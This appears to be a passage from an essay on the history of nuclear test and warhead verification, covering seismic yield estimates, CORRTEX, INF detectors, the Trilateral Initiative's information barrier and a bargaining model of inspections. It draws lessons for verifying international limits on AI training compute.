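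But the two sides were to exchange yields only once the treaty was ratified, and the US Senate twice failed to ratify it, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. The lack of data therefore helped prevent the ratification that would have supplied it. Even the exchange might not have satisfied the doubters because, as the *Executive Summary* of a 1988 study for Congress points out, the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields that the other reported.

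### From ground motion to kilotons

Seismologists estimate yield in two steps. They first calculate a magnitude from the P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth and arrive first:

$$m_b = \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{A}{T}\right) + C$$

Here $A$ is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, in nanometres, $T$ is the duration of one cycle of the wave in seconds, and $C$ corrects for the distance between the station and the explosion. They average the results from many stations, then convert the magnitude to a yield $Y$ in kilotons with a formula fitted to past explosions:

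$$m_b = a + b\log_{10} Y + \text{bias}$$

The US government kept its values of $a$ and $b$ secret, but Evernden and Marsh (1987) note that it had published enough American yields for outsiders to estimate the relationship for Nevada.

The bias term corrects for the difference in rock that would have made the 1960 magnitude limit stricter for the Soviet Union. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of P waves, while the rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, so the same explosion registers a larger magnitude there. American scientists had seen this effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for Longshot, an 80-kiloton device they exploded on an Alaskan island.

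The study for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), puts the difference between Nevada and the Soviet sites at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. Suppose it is 0.35, and that magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield. An analyst who ignores the bias will overestimate Soviet yields by a factor of

$$10^{0.35/0.75} \approx 2.9$$

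A perfectly legal test can then look like a gross violation:

| Bias correction applied | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test | Smallest Soviet test that appears to break the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 440 kilotons | 51 kilotons |
| 0.175 (half) | 260 kilotons | 88 kilotons |
| 0.35 (full) | 150 kilotons | 150 kilotons |

The middle row resembles what the United States did. In 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began to report Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977, the centre's scientific panel unanimously accepted that the estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested because it wanted to be sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. That aim is defensible for an intelligence service, but it led to regular false alarms.

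### Ten years of accusations

From 1981 until 1990, American administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Office of Technology Assessment printed independent estimates of the six largest explosions at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986, using the full correction of 0.35. The estimates ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153. Including surface waves, which largely bypass the hot rock, lowered the average to 150. The agreement between these averages proves little, because the researchers had chosen 0.35 to make the two kinds of wave agree. Still, a country that ignored the limit would be unlikely to produce a cluster of tests so close to it.

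About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed the limit, though the count depended on the method. By the same methods, about as many American tests appeared to exceed it. If a country tests right up to the limit, about half of those tests will appear to be slightly over it.

Officials also misdescribed the random error. The usual claim was that seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test has only about a 1 in 40 chance of producing a reading of 150 or less. For a 200-kiloton test the chance is about 1 in 5, and the chance that ten such tests would all give readings of 150 or less is under one in a million. A cheat cannot control the direction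 of random errors, so a verifier can detect cheating much more reliably from a series of tests than from a single reading.

Looking at the whole series does not reduce the bias, because it is a systematic error, like the uncertain energy cost behind β in power metering. Only a test of known yield in the same rock can remove the bias.

### A cable beside the bomb

President Reagan's administration wanted a different instrument. CORRTEX, which American scientists developed in the mid-1970s, uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom upwards, and a recorder on the surface times electrical pulses to measure how much cable is left. A bigger explosion produces a faster shock wave. For a few thousandths of a second, in the types of rock that the Americans had tested, its radius roughly follows

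$$R = 6.29\,Y^{1/3}\left(\frac{t}{Y^{1/3}}\right)^{0.475}$$

where $R$ is in metres and $t$ is the time since the explosion in milliseconds. After one millisecond, the shock wave from a 150-kiloton bomb has travelled 15.1 metres, and the one from a 100-kiloton bomb 14.1 metres. An error of one metre in the position of a cable, perhaps 700 metres underground, therefore changes the answer by about 50 kilotons.

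Analysts using CORRTEX also had to judge which part of the record to use. Piledriver, an American test in granite, yielded 62 kilotons. Analysing a 4.5-millisecond stretch of similar cable data gave an average of 110 kilotons, while a shorter stretch, chosen from experience with that rock, gave 60. The shape of the bomb's container mattered even more, since an unusual arrangement could change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. To get a good reading, the visitors would have to examine rock samples, watch the host lower the bomb into place, and restrict the size of the container.

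The Reagan administration complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory, and proposed CORRTEX for every test above 50 kilotons. CORRTEX would bring foreign staff and equipment to a secret site for each of those tests. It also could not measure an unannounced test, which was a drawback for the Soviet Union, since it had stopped testing in August 1985 and offered to stop for good if the United States did the same. Soviet seismologists said they could already estimate yields at their own site to within a factor of 1.2. American weapons laboratories found that the limits on containers would interfere with their tests, although they thought they could work within them for several years.

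The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would be no more accurate than well-calibrated seismology. The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for CORRTEX. In Nevada, P waves alone gave a factor of 1.45, and two other kinds of seismic measurement gave 1.74 and 2.13. Because the three had independent errors, a weighted average reduced the factor to 1.33. The office's study suggested using CORRTEX on a few Soviet tests to calibrate the site, then withdrawing it.

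### The 1988 experiment

In 1987, senior specialists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories went to Geneva to help the diplomats. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes their plan, in which each side would explode one device at its own test site and both sides would measure each explosion on site. The two foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1988. In June the governments carried out the data exchange they had planned in 1974, and the Soviet Union supplied the yields of five earlier tests.

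The Nevada explosion, Kearsarge, took place on 17 August, and the one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan followed in September. Several dozen Soviet visitors were present for Kearsarge. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX, the administration's preferred instrument, had measured its yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation. TASS, the Soviet news agency, pointed out that the distant seismometers the Americans distrusted had given 140 kilotons, the planned yield.

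The American negotiator, C. Paul Robinson, said that the test was clearly below the limit and that neither side had a problem with it. He was probably right, because if the true yield was 140 kilotons, CORRTEX was 11% to 16% too high, well within its stated error. Similar readings from Kazakhstan had supported accusations of cheating for years, but this time the Soviet visitors had seen how the Americans made the measurement and had their own figure to compare it with, which made a harmless explanation much easier to accept.

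Outside researchers learned less than they could have because the US government refused to publish the yield of the Soviet explosion or of the five earlier tests, even though, by van der Vink and Paine's account, Moscow had agreed to publication. They had to rely on a Soviet journal article that listed the yields of many older explosions. A Norwegian station had recorded suitable waves from four of the more recent ones, and all four fell within a factor of 1.3. Four points are a small sample, but they support the claim that calibrated seismology could match the cable's accuracy.

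Several participants thought the personal contact was more valuable than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, called it the main result. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, recalled that the two sides built trust by working through the job one step at a time. People who enjoyed a successful project may exaggerate its importance. Both teams were also trying to get the right answer, so the trial did not test whether either instrument could detect cheating.

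### What the 1990 protocol required

The negotiators used the experience to write a new protocol, and the US government softened its language about Soviet behaviour. In February 1990, the Bush administration said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and it was ratified on 11 December.

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, the protocol includes both seismic monitoring of all tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons and hydrodynamic measurement, the family of methods that includes CORRTEX. The governments did not have to decide which method was better, and each could compare the two.

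A trigger based on planned yield relies on the testing country's own declaration. The country could declare a 200-kiloton test as 40 kilotons to keep foreign monitors away, but distant seismometers would show the fivefold difference even with the old factor-of-two error. These seismometers are cheap and need nobody's permission, so they can be used to check compliance with the rule that governs the more intrusive on-site measurements.

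These rules came too late to matter much for the Soviet Union, their main target, which conducted its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before ratification.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Technical preparation for the complete test ban treaty took much longer. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), an account by an Italian seismologist who took part, traces it to a disappointing meeting of experts in Geneva in July 1973. Two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a monitoring system and wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments. The Geneva disarmament conference, which negotiates multilateral arms control treaties, created one on 22 July 1976.

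The Group of Scientific Experts had a narrow mandate. Its members had to specify a network of seismic stations, the links to carry its data, and the centres to process it. They did not have to say whether governments should ban tests, how many inspections were enough, or whether a particular country had cheated. Unlike the experts of 1958, they also had time to try out their network before governments based a treaty on it.

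Experts from 21 member states of the conference attended at least one of the first four sessions, and six other countries, including Australia and Norway, sent experts by invitation. The Soviet Union missed the first session in August 1976 but joined soon afterwards. Chinese experts were attending by 1986. Many of the same people returned year after year. Dahlman chaired the group from 1983 through its last meeting in 1996, and Oleg Kedrov of the Soviet Union appears in group photographs from 1978 to 1989.

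The group divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short list of measurements for each signal, such as its arrival time, amplitude and frequency. Level II was the full recording, or waveform, which a data centre would request only for events of special interest. Governments therefore did not have to send everything at first, which suited the slow communications of the 1970s.

### Three global trials

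The experts tested their designs mainly on natural earthquakes, which were well suited to this because they happen every day and no government needs to keep them secret.

| Trial | Data exchanged | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Level I measurements, mostly over the world weather service's network | Experimental international centres |
| 1991 | Level I and waveforms, about 3.1 megabytes a day | Four centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
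| 1995–2000 | Continuous recordings, from a planned 58 primary and 93 auxiliary seismic stations | One prototype centre, in Arlington |

In the first trial, analysts read their seismograms by eye and sent the measurements by telex, so a centre that received an odd arrival time had no recording to check it against. In August 1986, the Soviet Union proposed exchanging waveforms, which would have been politically and technically difficult a few years earlier. At 80 bits a second, a 1970s telex line would have taken more than three and a half days to transmit one day's data from the 1991 trial.

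Satellite links allowed the second trial to include waveforms. It used four centres so that neither superpower had to depend on the other's analysis, but somebody then had to reconcile their parallel results. The experts moved to a single centre for the third trial. To make that centre acceptable, they brought in scientists from many countries to help develop, run and evaluate it. All participants could receive the data and repeat the analysis in their own countries.

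More than 50 countries contributed to the third trial by running stations, sending data or supplying staff. The centre's reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events in about five years, or more than 50 a day. Engineers added new functions every few months, and the network grew to over 200 facilities, including some that detected sound waves in the sea and air or sampled the air for radioactive particles. The US Geological Survey and the International Seismological Centre used the bulletins to improve their earthquake catalogues. This gave the bulletins a useful check by people with no stake in a test ban, though again nobody was trying to hide an explosion.

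### From the trials to the 1996 treaty

Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996, while the third trial was getting under way, so they could argue about a network that was partly running. The final treaty provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, close to the numbers planned for the trial. The total of 170 is, by coincidence, also close to the number of control posts proposed in 1958. The treaty's three other networks, which detect sound in the oceans, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive material, followed the seismic model.

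The transfer was unusually direct. The prototype centre kept operating until February 2000, and its software moved to the permanent centre in Vienna in a series of releases that ended in 2002. Many of the experts joined the treaty organisation's staff or national delegations. The network now produces about 36 gigabytes of data a day.

The treaty also settles the 1958 dispute over who may order an inspection. The stations supply evidence, but the decision is a political one made by an Executive Council, which Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) describes as having 51 members from different regions. An inspection requires 30 votes, so a country that suspects another cannot send inspectors on its own authority, and the suspected country cannot veto the inspection.

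### Politics or measurement?

The measurements may not fully explain these changes, because Mikhail Gorbachev also came to power in the Soviet Union in 1985. By then, the experts had met for nine years without bringing a ban visibly closer. A technical agreement could achieve little alone. In 1979, for example, the United States proposed putting an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and Moscow accepted a few months later. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Washington tightened its technology controls and withdrew the offer.

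Van der Vink and Paine go further and call most of the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit spurious. In their view, officials who wanted to keep testing exaggerated the errors of seismology and promoted CORRTEX because it could not monitor a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, also said in 1988 that some colleagues saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues, since time spent on it would delay a ban. The administration's treatment of seismic data fits this account. In 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three stations around the Kazakh test site. A station clearly recorded a chemical explosion of just 10 tons from 255 kilometres away. The next year, members of Congress proposed 12 official stations. The White House refused but continued to complain that seismologists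 lacked Soviet data.

Van der Vink and Paine are not neutral. Paine worked for the group that installed the stations. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment study, so their article and the study are not independent. But Gaffney's account supports theirs, even though he opposed a test ban.

Politics probably decided when agreement became possible, but the experts' preparation affected how quickly governments could act and what they could agree on. By 1987, the weapons laboratories had a working cable and seismologists had understood the bias between the sites for two decades, so they could run a joint experiment within about a year. When the talks on a complete ban opened in 1994, the Geneva group had common data formats, two completed trials, a third in preparation, and scientists from rival states who had worked together for years. Without this preparation, negotiators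 would have had to design a global network during the talks.

Despite this preparation, the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Woo and Hoell, in *Leveraging the CTBT's verification provisions for promoting entry-into-force*, identify concerns about verification as a key reason, even though the monitoring system was far better than anything available in 1963. Thirty years after governments adopted the treaty, it is still not in force, because it needs ratification by 44 named states and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified. The stations send their data to Vienna provisionally, but no country can demand an on-site inspection under the treaty until it enters into force.

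## Measuring warheads without revealing their design

A government gives away few secrets by sharing seismic readings, because neighbouring countries can record much of the same ground motion. Warheads are harder to inspect, because the radiation that shows a container holds a nuclear weapon also carries information about its materials and design. American and Soviet negotiators first solved this problem in the late 1980s by keeping the measurement crude. Scientists later tried to take more revealing measurements while hiding the results from the inspectors. They built a working machine, but no inspector ever used it on a real stockpile.

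### One warhead or three

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which could fly 10,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators feared that a closed SS-25 canister could hide an SS-20. According to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, part of an inspection history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the only way the negotiators saw to tell the missiles apart from outside was by the number of warheads, since the SS-25 carried one and the SS-20 carried three.

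The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty gave inspectors the right to use radiation detectors but said little about how. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote down the full procedure only in December 1989, in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. *Neutron detection as a tool to monitor the Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty* (Marlow, 1991) traces the detector's progress from a vague mention to a working instrument to show how laboratory scientists influence policy when they judge what is feasible.

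Warheads give off fast neutrons, which pass through the canister, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. The detector only counted neutrons, so it revealed little about a warhead's design. The American kit was also simple, and included two detectors, two modified commercial counters, three pocket calculators and ten plastic bags to keep off the rain.

Before any inspection, the two sides needed benchmark readings. Under the memorandum, the Soviets presented nine canisters of each missile type and the Americans chose two of each. While the Americans watched, the Soviets took readings at 57 points on a grid beneath each canister and 16 more along its top and side. They measured each point twice, and a third time if the first two readings differed by more than 30%. Finally, the Americans picked one canister of each type for the Soviets to open, to confirm that it held the right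 missile.

At an inspection, the team could choose up to ten measurement points beneath a canister and four on top. The canister passed if every reading was within 50% of the SS-25 benchmark. Otherwise, the Soviets had to open it. They also had to open one canister of the inspectors' choice at every site, whatever the readings. The detector identified warheads rather than missiles, so an SS-20 refitted with a single warhead might have passed. Opening a canister at each site partly closed this gap.

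The host also had to trust the detector. The Americans brought three, and the Soviets chose one to buy and study for 30 days before deciding whether to allow the others. The Soviets could partly dismantle the other two in front of the Americans, who could then test that they still worked. Between inspections, the detectors stayed in sealed containers in a storeroom that could be opened only with both sides' keys. Baker and colleagues propose much the same procedure for vetting power meters on AI clusters.

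### An X-ray machine at the factory gate

The Votkinsk factory, near the Urals, had assembled SS-20 missiles and was still making SS-25s. About 30 American inspectors lived at its gate to check that no SS-20s came out. According to FAS, the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on the SS-25, so the inspectors had to detect a 20-centimetre difference in a missile that was inside a canister inside a railcar.

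CargoScan, an American X-ray machine large enough for a railcar, could measure the difference, which would span about 28 pixels of 7.2 millimetres each. But a full image could have shown how the missile worked. The memorandum therefore limited the image to strips along the top and bottom of the second stage, leaving out a band 139 centimetres wide down the middle. The Soviets could shield the rest of the missile, attach sensors to the railcar to see where the beam had fallen, and measure the X-rays with their own equipment. If an image showed too much, the Americans had to erase it while the Soviets watched, then scan again.

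The negotiators agreed that if the scanner broke down and the Americans could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could leave unscanned, unless the Soviet side or an event beyond anyone's control had caused the fault. A network tap on an AI cluster would need a similar clause for breakdowns.

The table compares the two instruments with the eight things a usable specification must state.

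| | Neutron detector | CargoScan |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Fast neutrons at up to 14 points | Length of the second stage |
| Detection limit | None stated, but readings may differ from the benchmark by 50% | None stated, but each pixel covers 7.2 millimetres |
| False-alarm rate | None stated | None stated |
| Where checks take place | Around closed canisters at missile bases | On a rail spur at the factory gate |
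| Who builds and inspects it | The US supplies it, and the Soviets study one of three | The US supplies it, and the Soviets check the beam |
| What data leave the site | Results in a report that both sides sign | Two signed paper copies of each image, in the monthly report |
| What follows an anomaly | The host opens the canister | A repeat scan, and the inspectors can have some canisters opened |
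| Who revises the text | Both governments, with immediate effect | Both governments, with immediate effect |

Like the AI texts of 2025 and 2026, the memorandum gives no probability of missing a violation or raising a false alarm. This omission mattered less for missiles because the two sides could settle a doubtful reading by looking inside the canister, while there is no equally quick way to settle a doubtful estimate of FLOP.

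### The dispute of March 1990

The memorandum specified the equipment at Votkinsk down to the make of the traffic lights, yet the two sides were in dispute within ten weeks. The Americans declared CargoScan ready in February 1990, but Soviet officials objected to the storage of images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the X-ray safety rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990), they also complained that some technical details did not match the memorandum. They mainly wanted the machine to photograph no more of the missile than necessary. The American commander replied that the treaty and the memorandum already authorised the use of CargoScan.

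On 1 March, a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, and the Soviets refused to move it into the scanner. The two sides agreed to put it in a nearby building, where they watched it together for more than a week. Justin Lifflander, then an American inspector, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that the factory faced fines for late delivery, which the Soviets put at $27,000. The Soviets also worried about what the X-rays might do to the missile's solid fuel.

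On 9 March, the Americans had the canister opened and saw what appeared to be an SS-25. The Soviets then took the missile away unscanned, and two more missiles followed. The US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister.

Each government then sent a small team of experts to Votkinsk. FAS reports that in five days they agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the scanner could do under the memorandum. The scanner was examining missiles by the end of the month. The experts probably agreed quickly because their governments had already accepted the scanner in principle, leaving only practical details to settle, such as how to store the images. The inspectors could also open canisters in the meantime, which gave Washington an alternative to accusing Moscow of cheating. By Lifflander's account, Washington called the incident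 an "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, after each side accused the other of breaking it. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that disputes about compliance become much harder to resolve once they are public. But the Votkinsk dispute had reached the newspapers by mid-March, so publicity doesn't always prevent a settlement.

### How an information barrier works

The INF inspectors only had to tell one warhead from three. Other disarmament agreements may require inspectors to confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from a weapon, and a measurement good enough to confirm this can reveal secrets about the weapon's design. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, under which the IAEA was to verify plutonium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons.

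*Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) considers material that has been processed until it can no longer reveal weapon secrets, which inspectors can measure openly, but the initiative dealt with plutonium still in classified forms. Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA, 2016) points out that the methods also had to comply with Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear powers from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors come from many countries, so showing them a weapon component could break this rule, which the IAEA exists to support.

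The experts' solution was to measure a few attributes, or general properties, and report only whether each one met a threshold. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from a research centre in Vienna, lists three:

| Attribute | Test | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium is present | The container emits gamma rays characteristic of plutonium | Gamma-ray detector |
| The plutonium is weapons-grade | There is less than 0.1 gram of plutonium-240 per gram of plutonium-239 | Gamma-ray detector |
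| There is enough of it | The mass is above 2 kilograms | Neutron counter and gamma-ray detector |

The mass test needs both instruments. Atoms of plutonium-240 sometimes split by themselves and release several neutrons at once. By counting how often neutrons arrive together, the machine can estimate how much plutonium-240 the container holds. The gamma rays give the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. Suppose the machine finds 150 grams of plutonium-240 and a ratio of 0.06. Then

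$$m_{239} = \frac{150}{0.06} = 2{,}500 \text{ grams}$$

and the total is about 2.65 kilograms, which passes. All these figures stay inside the information barrier, which works as follows:

1. The inspectors first test the machine in an open mode, with all the data on display, using unclassified plutonium samples.
2. The operators switch it to a secure mode, and the host places the sealed container in a shielded chamber.
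3. A computer behind the shielding analyses the readings and compares them with the thresholds.
4. The machine shows a green or red light for each attribute.
5. It then erases the data. If anybody opens it during a measurement, it cuts its own power.

Three lights reveal at most three bits of information about a container, but only if the thresholds are fixed. If the inspectors could change the mass threshold after each measurement, ten measurements with a perfect instrument would narrow a mass between 0 and 8 kilograms to a range about 8 grams wide.

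A fixed threshold also limits what the inspectors can detect. If each container should hold 4 kilograms, the host could remove almost 2 kilograms beforehand and still get a green light. Five such containers would yield more than 8 kilograms, the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium. The parties could raise the threshold, but a threshold close to the true mass would reveal it.

### Why nobody used the machine

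The experts took about four years to agree provisionally on the machine's general requirements and functions. They also prepared a model legal agreement and discussed who would pay for the inspections. In 2000, a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty called on the parties to complete the initiative and put it into practice. But elections brought new leaders to power in both countries, and Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the initiative, says they decided to "call it a success, and walk away".

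Work on the machine, known as AVNG, continued without them. Smith reports in *AVNG* that the United States paid for it and that VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, built and demonstrated it. The demonstration took place in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended, when no agreement required anyone to use the machine.

The change of leaders seems to be the main reason for this outcome, but the experts also had no finished machine to offer in 2002. Even in 2009, they had not worked out how inspectors could trust the lights on a machine built by a laboratory of the inspected country. The inspectors could test it on unclassified samples, but these may differ greatly from the real components, and nobody could show them the full data from a component to prove that the machine had judged it correctly.

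### Britain and Norway build one together

Britain and Norway tried joint construction in a project that began in 2007. Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway does not, so they had the same secrecy problem as the IAEA. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with the Norwegians playing the owners of a warhead and the British playing the inspectors. The mock warhead contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

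Scientists from both countries designed the information barrier together. It consisted of a gamma-ray detector connected to a simple electronic unit, which showed a green light if it detected the expected material and a red light if it did not. Later versions tested for weapons-grade plutonium.

When both sides design the equipment together, neither has to work out what a rival's circuit is for. But the device in the room may still not match the design. The partners were also allies with no real warhead to protect, so the exercise, like the joint nuclear tests of 1988, could not show how well the equipment would resist a determined cheat.

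### Leaks and rigged lights

As with network taps, the host fears a leak and the inspectors fear a rigged result. Each side could gain confidence in the measuring device by examining it in private, but the other would then fear tampering. Once the device has measured a real warhead, it may hold secrets, so the host can't let the inspectors take it home. The inspectors therefore never get to take apart the device whose result they relied on.

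No accepted method can rule out hidden functions in complex electronics, so one partial answer is to use very simple parts. In 2019, the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described an information barrier built around the 6502, a processor from 1975 with about 3,500 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. Nobody in 1975 was likely to sabotage a chip to deceive a warhead inspector decades later, and the 6502's circuits are large enough for a laboratory to check under a microscope.

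Another partial answer is to build several copies and choose between them at random. Suppose the host supplies ten devices. The inspectors pick one to use and four to take home and dismantle. If the host has rigged two of the ten, the chance that the inspectors use a rigged device and take home only honest ones is

$$\frac{2}{10} \times \frac{\binom{8}{4}}{\binom{9}{4}} = \frac{2}{10} \times \frac{70}{126} \approx 11\%$$

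The inspectors have a 67% chance of taking home at least one rigged device. Rigging more or fewer devices would not improve the host's chance of success, so cheating looks unattractive. The same method works in reverse when the inspectors supply the devices, as they did with the three INF neutron detectors.

These odds assume that the inspectors recognise a rigged device when they dismantle it. If they can't detect the sabotage and the host has put it in all ten devices, the host succeeds every time. Random choice therefore protects well against someone altering a few devices after manufacture, but not against a hidden flaw that all of them share. Building the devices jointly reduces the risk of such a flaw in the design, though the partners may still have to buy chips from a factory that neither fully trusts.

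### From warheads to model weights

The secrets in an AI data centre are model weights, training code and customers' data. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on AI training would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators managed. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, which was probably at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. Many states also let inspectors and their equipment near secrets.

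The nuclear record that Baker reviews is also encouraging because the strongest inspection systems that states have widely used have had no known major failures. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. IAEA inspectors, for example, concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Every strong system grew out of a weaker one, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before those of the more important long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI and giving it the legal powers to expand quickly.

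Baker's optimism depends on somebody first developing secure, affordable chip inspection methods that protect secrets. The nuclear record is less encouraging than Baker's conclusion suggests. Inspections under the American and Soviet missile treaties mostly involved simple measurements. The Trilateral Initiative, which put a computer between inspectors and classified plutonium, ended without a single inspection.

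The analogy works best for crude instruments. A slow power meter, like the INF neutron detector, reveals little and has few parts for the two sides to dispute. The analogy works much less well for re-running AI computations, because no simple processor can do that work at scale. AI researchers have instead proposed optical taps with separate processors for each side, and sealed rooms for the re-runs.

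Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, see a more basic difference. Arms control verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and AI has no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in advance. This is a good objection to treaties that limit what a model may do, but a weaker one to limits on compute, because inspectors can count chips and measure power, even if converting those measurements to FLOP is uncertain.

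Leaks also pose different risks for warheads and AI clusters. A single leaked number could reveal something important about a warhead. A slow leak from an AI cluster could carry out a short research result but not a large model's weights. However, stolen weights are useful immediately, while someone who learned a warhead's mass would still have to obtain the plutonium and build the weapon.

Baker notes that states are probably less willing to accept costly inspections for AI because they give AI security a lower priority, though that may change as the risks become more pressing. The cost would also recur, because each generation of chips would need new measurements and perhaps new vetting by both sides.

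## Why technical talks stall or succeed

American inspectors were X-raying Soviet missile canisters little more than two years after the INF Treaty banned the SS-20. The Trilateral Initiative's machine showed only three coloured lights, which reveal far less than an X-ray image, yet no inspector ever used it on a real stockpile. Protecting secrets well is therefore not enough to get an instrument into use. The table compares the five historical negotiations with the four AI instruments.

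| Case | Subject of dispute | Data shared | Who built the instrument | What it exposed | Political relations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban talks, 1958–63 | Number of suspicious tremors and of inspections | Some, with no agreed analysis | Nobody | Soviet territory, to foreign staff | Hostile | Partial ban without inspections |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974–90 | Size of Soviet tests | Yields, but only from 1988 | The US built the cable, and both sides had seismometers | A secret test site (cable) or very little (seismometers) | Hostile, then improving | New protocol in 1990 |
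| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–96 | Design of a global network | Earthquake records | Each country ran its own stations | Very little | Changeable | Network running, treaty not in force |
| INF detectors, 1987–90 | How to tell missiles apart, and what a scanner may record | Benchmark readings | The US, with Soviet checks | Warhead count, length of one stage | Improving | In use |
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | How to trust a machine that hides its data | Unclassified samples only | A Russian laboratory, with US money | Three yes-or-no answers | Cooperative, until new leaders lost interest | No inspections |
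| AI company records | What counts as training or research | In confidence, with a regulator | The company | How it uses its chips | Domestic regulation | EU law in force |
| Power meters | Energy per operation | Published tests | Researchers | Little, if readings are slow | Rivals with a narrow dialogue | Laboratory tests |
| Network taps | Whose chips to trust | A simulation | Nobody yet | All traffic, if someone rigs the tap | The same | A design |
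| Re-running computations | How large a mismatch to excuse | Published tests | Researchers | Weights and data, inside a sealed room | The same | Works for some finished models |

In the table's historical cases, governments put instruments into use only when relations were good or improving. Politics may not be the only cause, because relations, instruments and personal contacts all improved together in the late 1980s. Five cases are too few to separate these causes, but they show where each explanation fails.

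### When inspectors see too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom open their territory to inspectors to prove that they are keeping to an arms limit, even though arms races are expensive. They argue that access reveals more than compliance. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. The verifier must therefore see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that it would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal.

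They express this in a model of two states. Leaving out the small discount that the model applies to future gains, the prover will not cheat in secret if

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \lambda G - k$$

Here $\tau$ is the chance that the verifier detects a secret effort in a given period, $\lambda$ is the chance that the effort succeeds in that period, and $k$ is the cost of the effort. $G$ is what the prover would gain by succeeding rather than being caught and punished. $S$ is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and is the most the verifier can offer as a reward for compliance.

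With invented values of 10 for $S$, 60 for $G$ and 1 for $k$, the verifier needs at least a 44% chance of detecting a secret effort that has a 10% chance of success. If the effort's chance of success rises to 15%, the verifier needs a 76% chance of detecting it. Closer monitoring also reveals more secrets, which limits how much monitoring the prover can safely accept. If the verifier needs more than that, no deal is possible, even though a deal would save both sides money. In the model, the two sides could always make a deal if access revealed no secrets, however strong the temptation to cheat.

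In the 1920s and 1930s, the naval powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They did not limit aircraft, because that would have required inspections, and British officials feared that inspectors would discover how low Britain's military stocks had fallen. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to overthrow him.

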